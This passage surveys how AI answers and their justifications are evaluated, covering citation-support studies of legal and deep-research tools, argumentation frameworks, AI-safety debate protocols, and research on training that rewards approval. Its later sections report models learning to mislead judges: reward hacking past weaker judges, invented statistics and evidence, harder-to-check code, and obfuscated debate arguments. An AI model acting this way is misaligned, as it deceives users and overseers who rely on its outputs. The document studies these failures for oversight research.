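*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) provides an even cleaner comparison, because the text of the answers, and therefore their correctness, stayed the same while the citations changed. Llama-3.1-70B answered ALCE questions with its own citations, which had a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1%. A much smaller model then cited sources for the same answers, with a recall of 54.8% and a precision of 65.9%.

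These figures are averages, so they don't show how often an answer was right but unsupported, or wrong but supported. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study of legal research tools, comes closer because its graders judged each response by hand. The team put 202 questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024. A response counted as correct if it was accurate and relevant, and as grounded if valid legal sources supported its key claims.

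| Result | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Refused to answer, or correct with a key claim uncited | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Incorrect, or correct with a source that does not support it | Over 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 | Over 1 in 6 |

An answer can be correct or incorrect, and supported or unsupported, which gives four combinations. Only the top row matches one of them. The middle row mixes refusals with correct answers, and the bottom row mixes incorrect answers with correct ones that cite the wrong source. The scheme has no row for answers that are incorrect but supported.

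One response in the study shows why a grader should check whether the cited source supports an answer even when the answer is wrong. Ask Practical Law AI answered that a person under a domestic-violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The article it cited reported that the region's appeals court had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders. The answer was wrong at the time, and the article contradicted it. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in June 2024, so the same answer would now be correct, but the article would still not support it.

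The percentages are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study seems to have tested older versions of the products. It also notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

### Deep-research systems

Deep-research systems search the web, often dozens of times, and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on research questions. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. The paper calls this last score factual accuracy, but it measures support, because a true claim scores 0 if the cited page doesn't contain it.

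As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine information from too many pages.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The evaluation checks each sentence against one cited page at a time, so a sentence that combines information from three pages can fail against all three. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if it belongs to only the last one. Both rules penalise reports that draw on many sources, and a model that has searched more will probably write such reports.

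Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which the cited pages supported 78% of claims for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also describes DRACO, which scores citation quality and factual accuracy separately on tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. As with the invented table of 100 answers, the overlap between the two can't be worked out from the totals. Even if the scores were simple shares of the same claims, anywhere from 33% to 65% of the claims could have passed both tests.

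The model that writes a report may never see the web pages it cites. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies, one model plans the work, others search and write short notes, and another turns the notes into a report. Raters check the report's sentences against the plan, the notes and a list of sources. A sentence can match a note that misreports the web page. This scoring helps developers find out which model made a mistake, but a reader who follows the citation needs the page itself to support the sentence.

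### Four hard cases

The assistant that accurately quoted the faulty 2020 guidance on carers' earnings would get full marks for attribution. AIS is designed to separate whether a model reports its source accurately from whether the source is right. A developer needs to know which of the two went wrong, since a better model would not have corrected the guidance.

The Stanford team asked the legal tools for a case holding that someone who walks past solar panels can be guilty of stealing the sunlight the panels would have received. The right answer is that no such case exists, but probably no document says so, which would make the answer's citation recall 0. An evaluator could admit a record of the search into R, including the databases and search terms. This record would support the claim that the search found nothing and, if the search was thorough, the claim that there is probably no such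 case.

Suppose one reliable study finds that a drug prevents strokes and another finds that it does not. An answer that cites only the first study can get full marks for attribution, and so can the opposite answer that cites only the second. Attribution therefore can't replace justifiability, which requires weighing both studies. ALCE does handle an answer well if it cites both studies for the claim that the evidence is mixed, because neither study supports that claim alone.

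Some disagreements between sources disappear once a grader considers the sources' rank. Lexis+ AI described a question of employment law as unsettled in one federal circuit, citing a recent decision by that circuit's appeals court alongside lower-court rulings. The appeals court's decision was binding, so the lower-court rulings did not leave the question open.

Some claims follow only from several sources together. Suppose three web pages give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, but no page gives the total of 558 minutes. Rashkin and colleagues allow this kind of arithmetic, though they warn that raters also have to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions. ALCE accepts the total if the sentence cites all three pages and the checker can add. In Onweller and colleagues' evaluation,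 the same sentence could fail three times, once for each page. An evaluation of research reports should join the cited pages before checking a claim, because combining sources is a large part of the purpose of these reports.

### Rules on source quality

A rule on source quality limits which documents are admissible. The Stanford graders applied one when they rejected cases from the wrong region and cases that a later court had overruled. Such inapplicable sources contributed to 38% of the faulty responses from Lexis+ AI, 23% of those from Westlaw and 34% of those from Practical Law. A grader who checked only whether the source contained the claim could have missed many of these faulty responses.

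Such rules have to cover the cited point as well as the document. One response in the study relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned, for its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022. A filter for overruled cases would not have removed this citation.

A rule about source quality keeps the support score separate from correctness only if a grader can apply it without knowing the right answer. She can check a document's publisher, date and legal status this way. But if the rule accepts a source only when it is right about the point in question, she needs an answer key, and the score no longer measures anything separate from correctness.

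A publisher's track record falls between these extremes. Suppose an evaluator accepts only publishers whose statements are true 95% of the time. Calculating that figure requires knowing which past statements were true, but a grader can apply the rule to a new answer without knowing whether the answer is true. The rule makes supported answers more likely to be correct, but an answer that accurately repeats one of the false statements still passes.

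In law, checking a source's status can come close to answering the question. For example, whether the constitutional test from *Casey* still applies depends on whether *Casey* is still good law, so a grader who looks up the case's status has found the answer. The Stanford measure of groundedness is therefore closer to correctness than AIS is. A grader learns much less from checking status in medicine, because a guideline can be current and official but wrong about a drug.

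Huang and colleagues want graders to look beyond the cited sources, because a report can accurately quote an outdated or disputed paper, or cite only the papers that support its conclusion. Checking each claim against the whole scientific literature would catch many such cases. This widens R until a supported claim is about as likely to be true as present knowledge allows. However, scoring then takes much more work, and the score no longer measures whether a reader can verify the claim from the citation provided.

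To keep the two measures separate, an evaluator can have one person decide which sources are admissible before anyone sees the answers. A second person can then score how well those sources support the answers, and a third can score correctness with the answer key.

The system also has to apply the rule to the documents the model reads, not just to the citations it displays. The Stanford team often saw Westlaw's tool state a legal rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the filter removed the citation but kept the claim, so users lost the link that would have shown them the problem.

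## Defence against critical questions

Every sentence of an answer can match its source while the argument connecting the sentences fails. An assistant might accurately quote a drug trial in adults and a dosage table, then draw an unsafe conclusion about a child. A grader can look for such faults by questioning the argument as a sceptical listener would. The answer counts as justified if its author can meet these objections to its argument. The grader doesn't need to know the right answer to raise objections or assess the replies, so she can use the test on questions without an answer key.

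### Walton's argumentation schemes

The philosopher Douglas Walton sorted everyday arguments into recurring patterns called schemes, and described dozens of them in a 2008 book with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. In an argument from expert opinion, for instance, the arguer says that someone is an expert in a field and that this expert considers a claim in the field true, and concludes that the claim is true. The conclusion is provisional. A listener may accept it until one of the scheme's critical questions exposes a problem:

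- How credible is the person as an expert?
- Does the claim belong to the person's own field?
- What exactly did the person say, and does it imply the claim?
- Is the person honest and unbiased?
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence does the person have?

Suppose an assistant tells a carer that officials can't average her earnings, and cites a benefits adviser as its evidence. Asking the third question might reveal that the adviser said only that officials rarely do it. That would defeat the argument, although the conclusion could still be true for another reason.

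Each argument scheme has its own critical questions, so the choice of argument determines which objections the arguer must answer. Someone who argues from an analogy has to show that the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, while someone who argues from consequences has to show that those consequences are likely. A grader who follows the scheme can't fail an argument from consequences just because she prefers arguments from duty.

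Critical questions can also show that R, the set of admissible reasons, is too small. The assistant limited to the 2020 guidance on carers' earnings could quote it accurately and explain who issued it. But if asked, it could not say whether other authorities agreed, because the 1996 regulation is outside R.

### Govier's three conditions

A grader also needs a standard for judging the replies. Trudy Govier, who wrote a widely used textbook on argument, gives three conditions for a good argument. Its premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together give sufficient grounds for it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, point out that premises must be relevant to give sufficient grounds, but relevant premises can still be insufficient. For example, one friend's good meal at a restaurant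 is a relevant reason to think the restaurant is reliable, but it isn't enough.

Requiring sufficient grounds is much like requiring that W, the strength of support, reach the standard s. A false answer can meet all three conditions because its premises need only be acceptable, not true.

### Dung's admissible sets

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignored the content of arguments and considered only which ones attack which. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of the attacks between them. He then defined three properties:

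- A set S of arguments is **conflict-free** if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument A is **acceptable** with respect to S if, for every argument that attacks A, some argument in S attacks it back.
- S is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and every argument in it is acceptable with respect to S.

Dung calls a set of arguments "admissible" if it can defend itself. This sense is unrelated to the admissible reasons in R, so we can call Dung's admissible sets "defensible positions" instead.

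Contradictory answers can both be defensible, although at most one is true. In the simplest example, two arguments attack each other. A is "Nixon is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican", and B is "Nixon is a pacifist, because he is a Quaker". A alone is a defensible position because it attacks B, its only attacker, and B alone is defensible for the same reason. A and B together are not defensible, because they conflict.

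Adding an argument can break such a tie. In another of Dung's examples, two people from warring countries dispute whose government is blocking peace talks. The first says that the other's government refuses to recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, so the two arguments attack each other. The first then says that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own government's refusal. Nothing attacks this new argument, so the first speaker wins. He might no longer win if the second speaker could answer the accusation. This result, like J, the score for justifiability, depends on what the evaluator has included.

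### Acceptance in some positions or in all

Dung calls a defensible position a preferred extension if adding any further arguments would make it indefensible. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension. A sceptical reasoner, in one common sense of the term, accepts only arguments that belong to all of them. The credulous reasoner would accept either argument about Nixon, and the sceptical one would accept neither.

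Dung's own sceptical rule is stricter. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument they defend, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. In the dispute about peace talks, the rule accepts the accusation of terrorism and then the first speaker's original complaint. In the Nixon case it accepts nothing, because each argument has an attacker.

The two sceptical rules can disagree. Suppose a carer earned more than the limit one week, and officials must average her pay over either four weeks or twelve, with equally good arguments for each. Both averages are below the limit. The arguments for the two periods attack each other, and each defeats the objection that she earned too much that week. The claim that she keeps her benefit is therefore in both preferred extensions, so a reasoner who accepts whatever is in every preferred extension can accept it without choosing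 a period. Dung's stricter rule accepts nothing here. It rejects both averaging arguments because nothing else defends either one against the other, and without them the claim has no accepted defence against the objection.

A credulous grader can pass two contradictory answers, just as incompatible positions can both have substantial authority under the American tax rule. A sceptical grader never does this, but she may pass no answer at all on contested questions. Neither grader considers how strong the arguments are, so a weak objection has the same effect as a strong one unless whoever draws up the framework excludes the weak one.

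In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had a language model draw up a framework of arguments about whether a disability-rights campaigner could sue a hotel over its website when she never intended to stay there. The US Supreme Court left this question open in December 2023, when it dismissed the case as moot. From 164 pages of briefs, the model extracted 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 relations of support between them. A program can then calculate which positions are defensible, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

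The calculation is reliable only if the model has identified the attacks correctly. The paper includes a script, also written by the model, that confirms that every attack connects two listed arguments. The script also prints a success message for the order in which the parties filed their briefs, but it doesn't compare any dates. Bowers and Ludäscher accept that experts would still have to check the legal content.

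### Nine models and 200 dilemmas

Henselmans and colleagues used critical questions to test language models on 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. They took the dilemmas from an existing collection, MoralChoice, but left out its suggested answers so that models could respond freely. The test had four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict on the dilemma. The researchers separated the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it presented with the verdict.
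2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main scheme in each of these two texts, usually from a list of 13 that suit moral questions, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions, once to defend its reasoning and once to defend its justification.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored each defence.

The judges marked every reply for acceptability, relevance and grounds, and then marked the whole defence for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Each mark was "not met", "partially met" or "fully met". A defence failed if it received even one "not met".

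Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 sets of scores, which the study calls cells. Of these, 400 are missing because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and another 22 because of refusals and technical errors, which leaves 6,778.

| Model | Defences that failed | Average score (0 to 1) | Stability of position (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
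| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. Claude has the same average score as DeepSeek but fails about 13 times as often. The judges found Claude's individual claims more acceptable than DeepSeek's, but gave Claude the lowest mark for overall sufficiency in 51.1% of cases. Llama often ignored the required answer format, which probably lowered its scores.

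The two judges agreed on whether a defence failed in 89.6% of 3,389 pairs, and people settled the other 352. That figure overstates the judges' reliability because only 18.2% of defences failed, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is roughly 0.65, which is good but far from perfect. The judges also agreed least on the two models with most of the failures, disagreeing on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's.

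### Hedging and low scores

Most failures came from insufficient grounds, and almost none from irrelevance. The defences with the weakest grounds were about as long as those with the strongest, but they used more words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could", at 1.34 per hundred words against 0.88 in the other defences. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 34% of the defences that scored low for sufficiency and 17% of the rest.

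The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their arguments in only 144 cells (2.1%), all of which also failed on sufficiency. Even for Claude the share was 9.3%, less than a fifth of the share that failed on sufficiency. In most of the sufficiency failures, therefore, the model weakened or narrowed its claim without giving it up.

Conceding a point in response to a critical question can be the right thing to do. Suppose a model advises a nurse to report a colleague who seems drunk at work, and is then asked whether illness could explain the symptoms. The model replies that it might, and that the nurse should first make sure the patients are safe and then ask the colleague. This reply improves the advice but makes the original verdict look less well supported. A model that insisted on reporting the colleague at once might score higher on justifiability, so training on these scores could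 reward models for refusing to revise their advice when they should.

Henselmans and colleagues think the low scores came from conditions that models added only under questioning, usually without openly retracting anything, although they were free to give a conditional verdict from the start. They compare this to a debater who avoids commitment whenever the discussion becomes difficult. But they acknowledge that their scoring measures only whether a claim has narrowed, not whether the narrowing was warranted. Searching for phrases such as "you're right" didn't settle that question, because 96.7% of defences contained none.

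They conclude that evaluators should give a model a role and a responsibility towards someone in the conversation who can accept or reject its concessions. That would help, although a person may accept a bad concession out of politeness. An evaluator could also let the model restate its verdict after the questions, then score whether its final reasons support that verdict. Evaluators could also mix sound objections with spurious ones and check whether the model accepts the sound ones and rejects the rest. They would need to know which objections were sound, but not which verdict was right.

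Henselmans and colleagues think the results count against the idea that models only imitate moral reasoning, at least if such imitation would fail under specific questions. All nine models usually gave relevant replies with some support. However, a model trained on many published arguments has also been trained on many replies to objections, so it may be able to imitate a defence too.

### Judges that were also subjects

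Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the critical questions for every model, scored the replies and was also one of the nine models tested. Henselmans and colleagues are reassured that when GPT-5.4 scored Claude's defences, it failed them on sufficiency about as often as Claude did. Claude's poor result therefore doesn't come from being unusually harsh on itself. But this check doesn't cover the questions, which may have suited some models' arguments better than others.

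GPT-5.4 was both a judge and a subject, and it had the best result. Favouritism probably doesn't explain its low failure rate, because the two judges disagreed on only 0.5% of its defences, but favouritism could still have raised its average score. Both judges may also share a bias towards decisive answers, which their agreement with each other can't rule out. The paper suggests a panel of at least four judges from different model families.

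### Reasoning and justification compared

In this study, for all eight models whose reasoning the judges could read, the reasoning was easier to defend against critical questions than the polished justification that followed it. The differences were small, about 0.03 for grounds and 0.04 for acceptability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the relevance of individual replies did not clearly differ.

One explanation is that models set out more risks and trade-offs in their reasoning than in text meant for a user. Another is that the test favoured the reasoning. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back in before asking about it. A model defending its reasoning therefore had both texts in front of it, while a model defending its justification had only one. Henselmans and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that they haven't excluded the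 second. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was only a summary supplied by the developer. (Whether any of this reasoning actually produced the verdict is a question of faithfulness, which these scores don't measure.)

The two texts also used different argument schemes in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, perhaps because concrete outcomes are easier to defend in a short text. One model assigned all the labels, so some of these changes may only reflect inconsistent labelling. But where the scheme changed, the critical questions differed too, which makes the two defences' scores harder to compare.

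### Flaws that nobody can find

Critical questions work only if they reach the faulty part of an argument. Research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, has found a kind of argument that can prevent this. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which nearly every step was right. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

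Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the two cases will look almost the same to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests can show that a number this large is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could use that ability to find the factors. A judge might suspect this argument because factoring is known to be hard, but the physics arguments had no such warning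 sign.

To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that would support her answer and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for it with further subclaims of the same kind. After many rounds, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Obfuscated arguments also show why a grader can't apply the standard of support to each step separately. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, so W has to measure the support that the whole argument gives. *Vavilov* tells judges not to hunt for errors line by line. This is sensible when a serious flaw is likely to be visible, but judges who follow it can miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

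*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a plan for using debate to argue that an AI system is safe, treats this as the main reason a debate might reach the wrong result.

### Replies from debate research

An early solution was to have the debaters write out the full argument in a form people can check. This works, but it gives up the main advantage of debate, that a judge has to examine only a small part of a large argument.

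Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the debate format so that a debater can defeat a flawed argument without finding the flaw. The first debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and the second, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can assign low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular one is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, defeat dishonest arguments this way without much more computation than Alice uses.

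However, Bob can also cast doubt on correct arguments. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If every argument she can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even though it is true. Alice therefore loses some debates that she deserves to win so that she wins fewer that she deserves to lose. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, after an error in an earlier version undermined its main theorem.)

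*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, both debaters agree that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of exposing an error. Ten picks give him about a 95% chance.

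If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she loses. Random checking saves more work when each paper's soundness depends on further subclaims. With three levels like the first example, a full check would cover 970,299 subclaims, while about 300 random paths would give Bob a 99% chance of finding an error.

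This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier protocol's holds only on average. The paper also proves that no protocol can need substantially fewer checks if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions, with no information about how people reach them.

Both protocols suit conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence. Many good legal arguments lack this overlap because they can depend on the meaning of a single word. Mathematical proofs lack it too, though a proof assistant can check every step. The proofs about debate also treat the human judge's answers to the smallest questions as correct. For a moral dilemma, those proofs would at most guarantee that the result follows from people's judgments, which may be in dispute.

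Experiments with real debates have given mixed results:

- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, added a critic to code and logic problems. It helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.
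- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.
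- Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

Human judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

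These experiments used questions with known answers and fairly short arguments, so they are weak evidence about long arguments built to hide a flaw. Without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. That is enough to point out a wrong step in a competition problem, but it may be too little to explain why a long argument can't be trusted when the critic can't locate the error.

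## Justified answers and merely convincing ones

Citation checks, critical questions and debates all end with a person or a model judging whether a justification is good enough. The judge can report only how the justification seemed, so a high score may mean that the reasons support the answer or only that the text is convincing.

Suppose two assistants tell a carer that officials can average her earnings, and both cite a page that doesn't mention averaging. The first gives only the link, while the second adds a confident summary and two more links to unrelated rules. The sources support neither answer, so if graders pass the second more often, the difference in pass rates measures how persuasive the answers are.

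Most research on this problem uses questions with known answers and counts how often readers accept wrong answers. The results give some idea of how far to trust graders who don't have an answer key.

### Error verifiability

A justification has high error verifiability if it helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues collect two verdicts on each answer, one from a rater who sees only the question and the answer, and one from a rater who also sees the justification. They sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the first verdict was right. In each cell they work out the share of second verdicts that are right, and then average the four shares:

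v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

TP, FN, TN and FP stand for true positive, false negative, true negative and false positive. They describe the first verdict, made before anyone read the justification. For example, the FP cell holds wrong answers that were first judged right.

Suppose a system gives 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. One reader accepts every answer, while another reads each justification carefully.

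| Cell | Answers | Accepts everything: right verdicts | Careful reader: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first accepted (TP) | 80 | 80 (1.00) | 76 (0.95) |
| Correct, first rejected (FN) | 10 | 10 (1.00) | 8 (0.80) |
| Wrong, first rejected (TN) | 4 | 0 (0.00) | 3 (0.75) |
| Wrong, first accepted (FP) | 6 | 0 (0.00) | 3 (0.50) |
| v_bal | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both readers judge 90 of the 100 answers correctly, but only the careful one catches any errors. A reader who rejected everything or tossed a coin would also score about 0.5.

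*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a simpler measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is 10% for the first reader. The second reader accepts 88 answers, 4 of them wrong, so her false trust is about 4.5%. However, false trust depends heavily on how accurate the system is. If half the answers were wrong and the second reader still accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers, her false trust would rise to 30%. False trust is useful for measuring the risk users run with a particular system, but v_bal is better for comparing justifications.

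Neither measure can replace J, the justifiability score. If a false answer accurately quoted the faulty 2020 guidance on carers' earnings, a reader who trusted that guidance would accept the answer, and v_bal would fall even though the justification was as good as the admissible reasons allowed. A muddled justification that made its mistake obvious would raise v_bal.

### Better models with less visible errors

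The 19 students in Zhu and colleagues' study judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student rated eight answers each way, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance. The students could already check most of these problems themselves, so the justifications could add little.

The justifications helped the three small model judges much more. When these judges had to answer immediately, justifications raised their accuracy on these problems from 55.0% to 84.8%. Letting them reason briefly first, without any justification, helped about as much, raising it to 85.0%.

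Zhu and colleagues then followed two open model families, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through their training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, for Tulu on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Error verifiability hardly changed overall, but on GSM8K it fell after direct preference optimization, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. For Tulu, the share of correct verdicts in the FP cell dropped from 0.717 to 0.602. They suggest this is probably because the stage makes every justification more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes clues to the errors.

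A similar pattern appeared across seven models and five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest error verifiability, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers.

This doesn't prove that better models write more misleading justifications. An accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where any rater would struggle. Sorting answers by the first verdict removes some of this difference, but the wrong answers in a strong model's FP cell may still be subtler than those in a weak model's. A fairer test would compare how two models justify the same wrong answer to the same question. The raters were also small models, and stronger ones might have caught more mistakes.

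### Making errors easier to see

Changing the style of a justification helped little. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language, without changing the answer. All three styles lowered v_bal on GSM8K for every model they tried, and simpler language lowered it most, by 0.06 to 0.08. Making a model sound unsure when its confidence was low also failed, because the confidence measures did not identify its wrong answers well. Hedging every answer usually worked about as well as hedging only the low-confidence ones.

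Two methods did work, and both added information. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the justification with several other attempts at the same question, notes where they differ, and rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but gave no consistent gain on factual questions. For those, Zhu and colleagues used oracle-rephrase, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each factual claim and the rewritten justification marks the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

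Oracle-rephrase improves what the reader sees, but its success depends on the checker having more knowledge than the model that answered. A developer with such a checker could ask it the question directly. The method is more useful when the checker has documents that the first model lacked, because the reader can then trace the checker's objections to a source. Another approach, prover-verifier training, rewards a model for writing solutions that a weaker checker can judge correctly.

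### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made the first systematic attempt to show that training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. They distinguish three rewards:

- **R\*** is what the developer wants, which here is a correct answer.
- **R^human** is the verdict of a person with limited time.
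- **R^train** is the automatic score that stands in for R^human during training, such as a reward model's.

R^train can rise without R\* if the model learns to exploit people's weaknesses as judges.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. They trained it twice, once with a reward model built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and once with a general one built from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. A pilot study had shown that people checked such programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

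Thirty-five people then judged the arguments, with the text in front of them and three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
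| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by the later mistakes being on harder questions. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for the arguments and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

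The earlier model often defended wrong answers badly. It sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other, or invented quotations that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

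The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on R\*. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptances increased much less than with R^train. On the reading task, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. This reward did not depend on the explanation, so training did not favor better explanations. Rewarding only correctness can therefore give users better answers that they cannot easily recognize as better.

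### A reward model without the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the reading task, which they report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and its reward couldn't be based on whether its answers were correct, so training could only improve how the argument sounded.

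The three critics gave both models the full story and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also prompted it to reason before answering. Under the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they reran the original set-up, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they kept the new model but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

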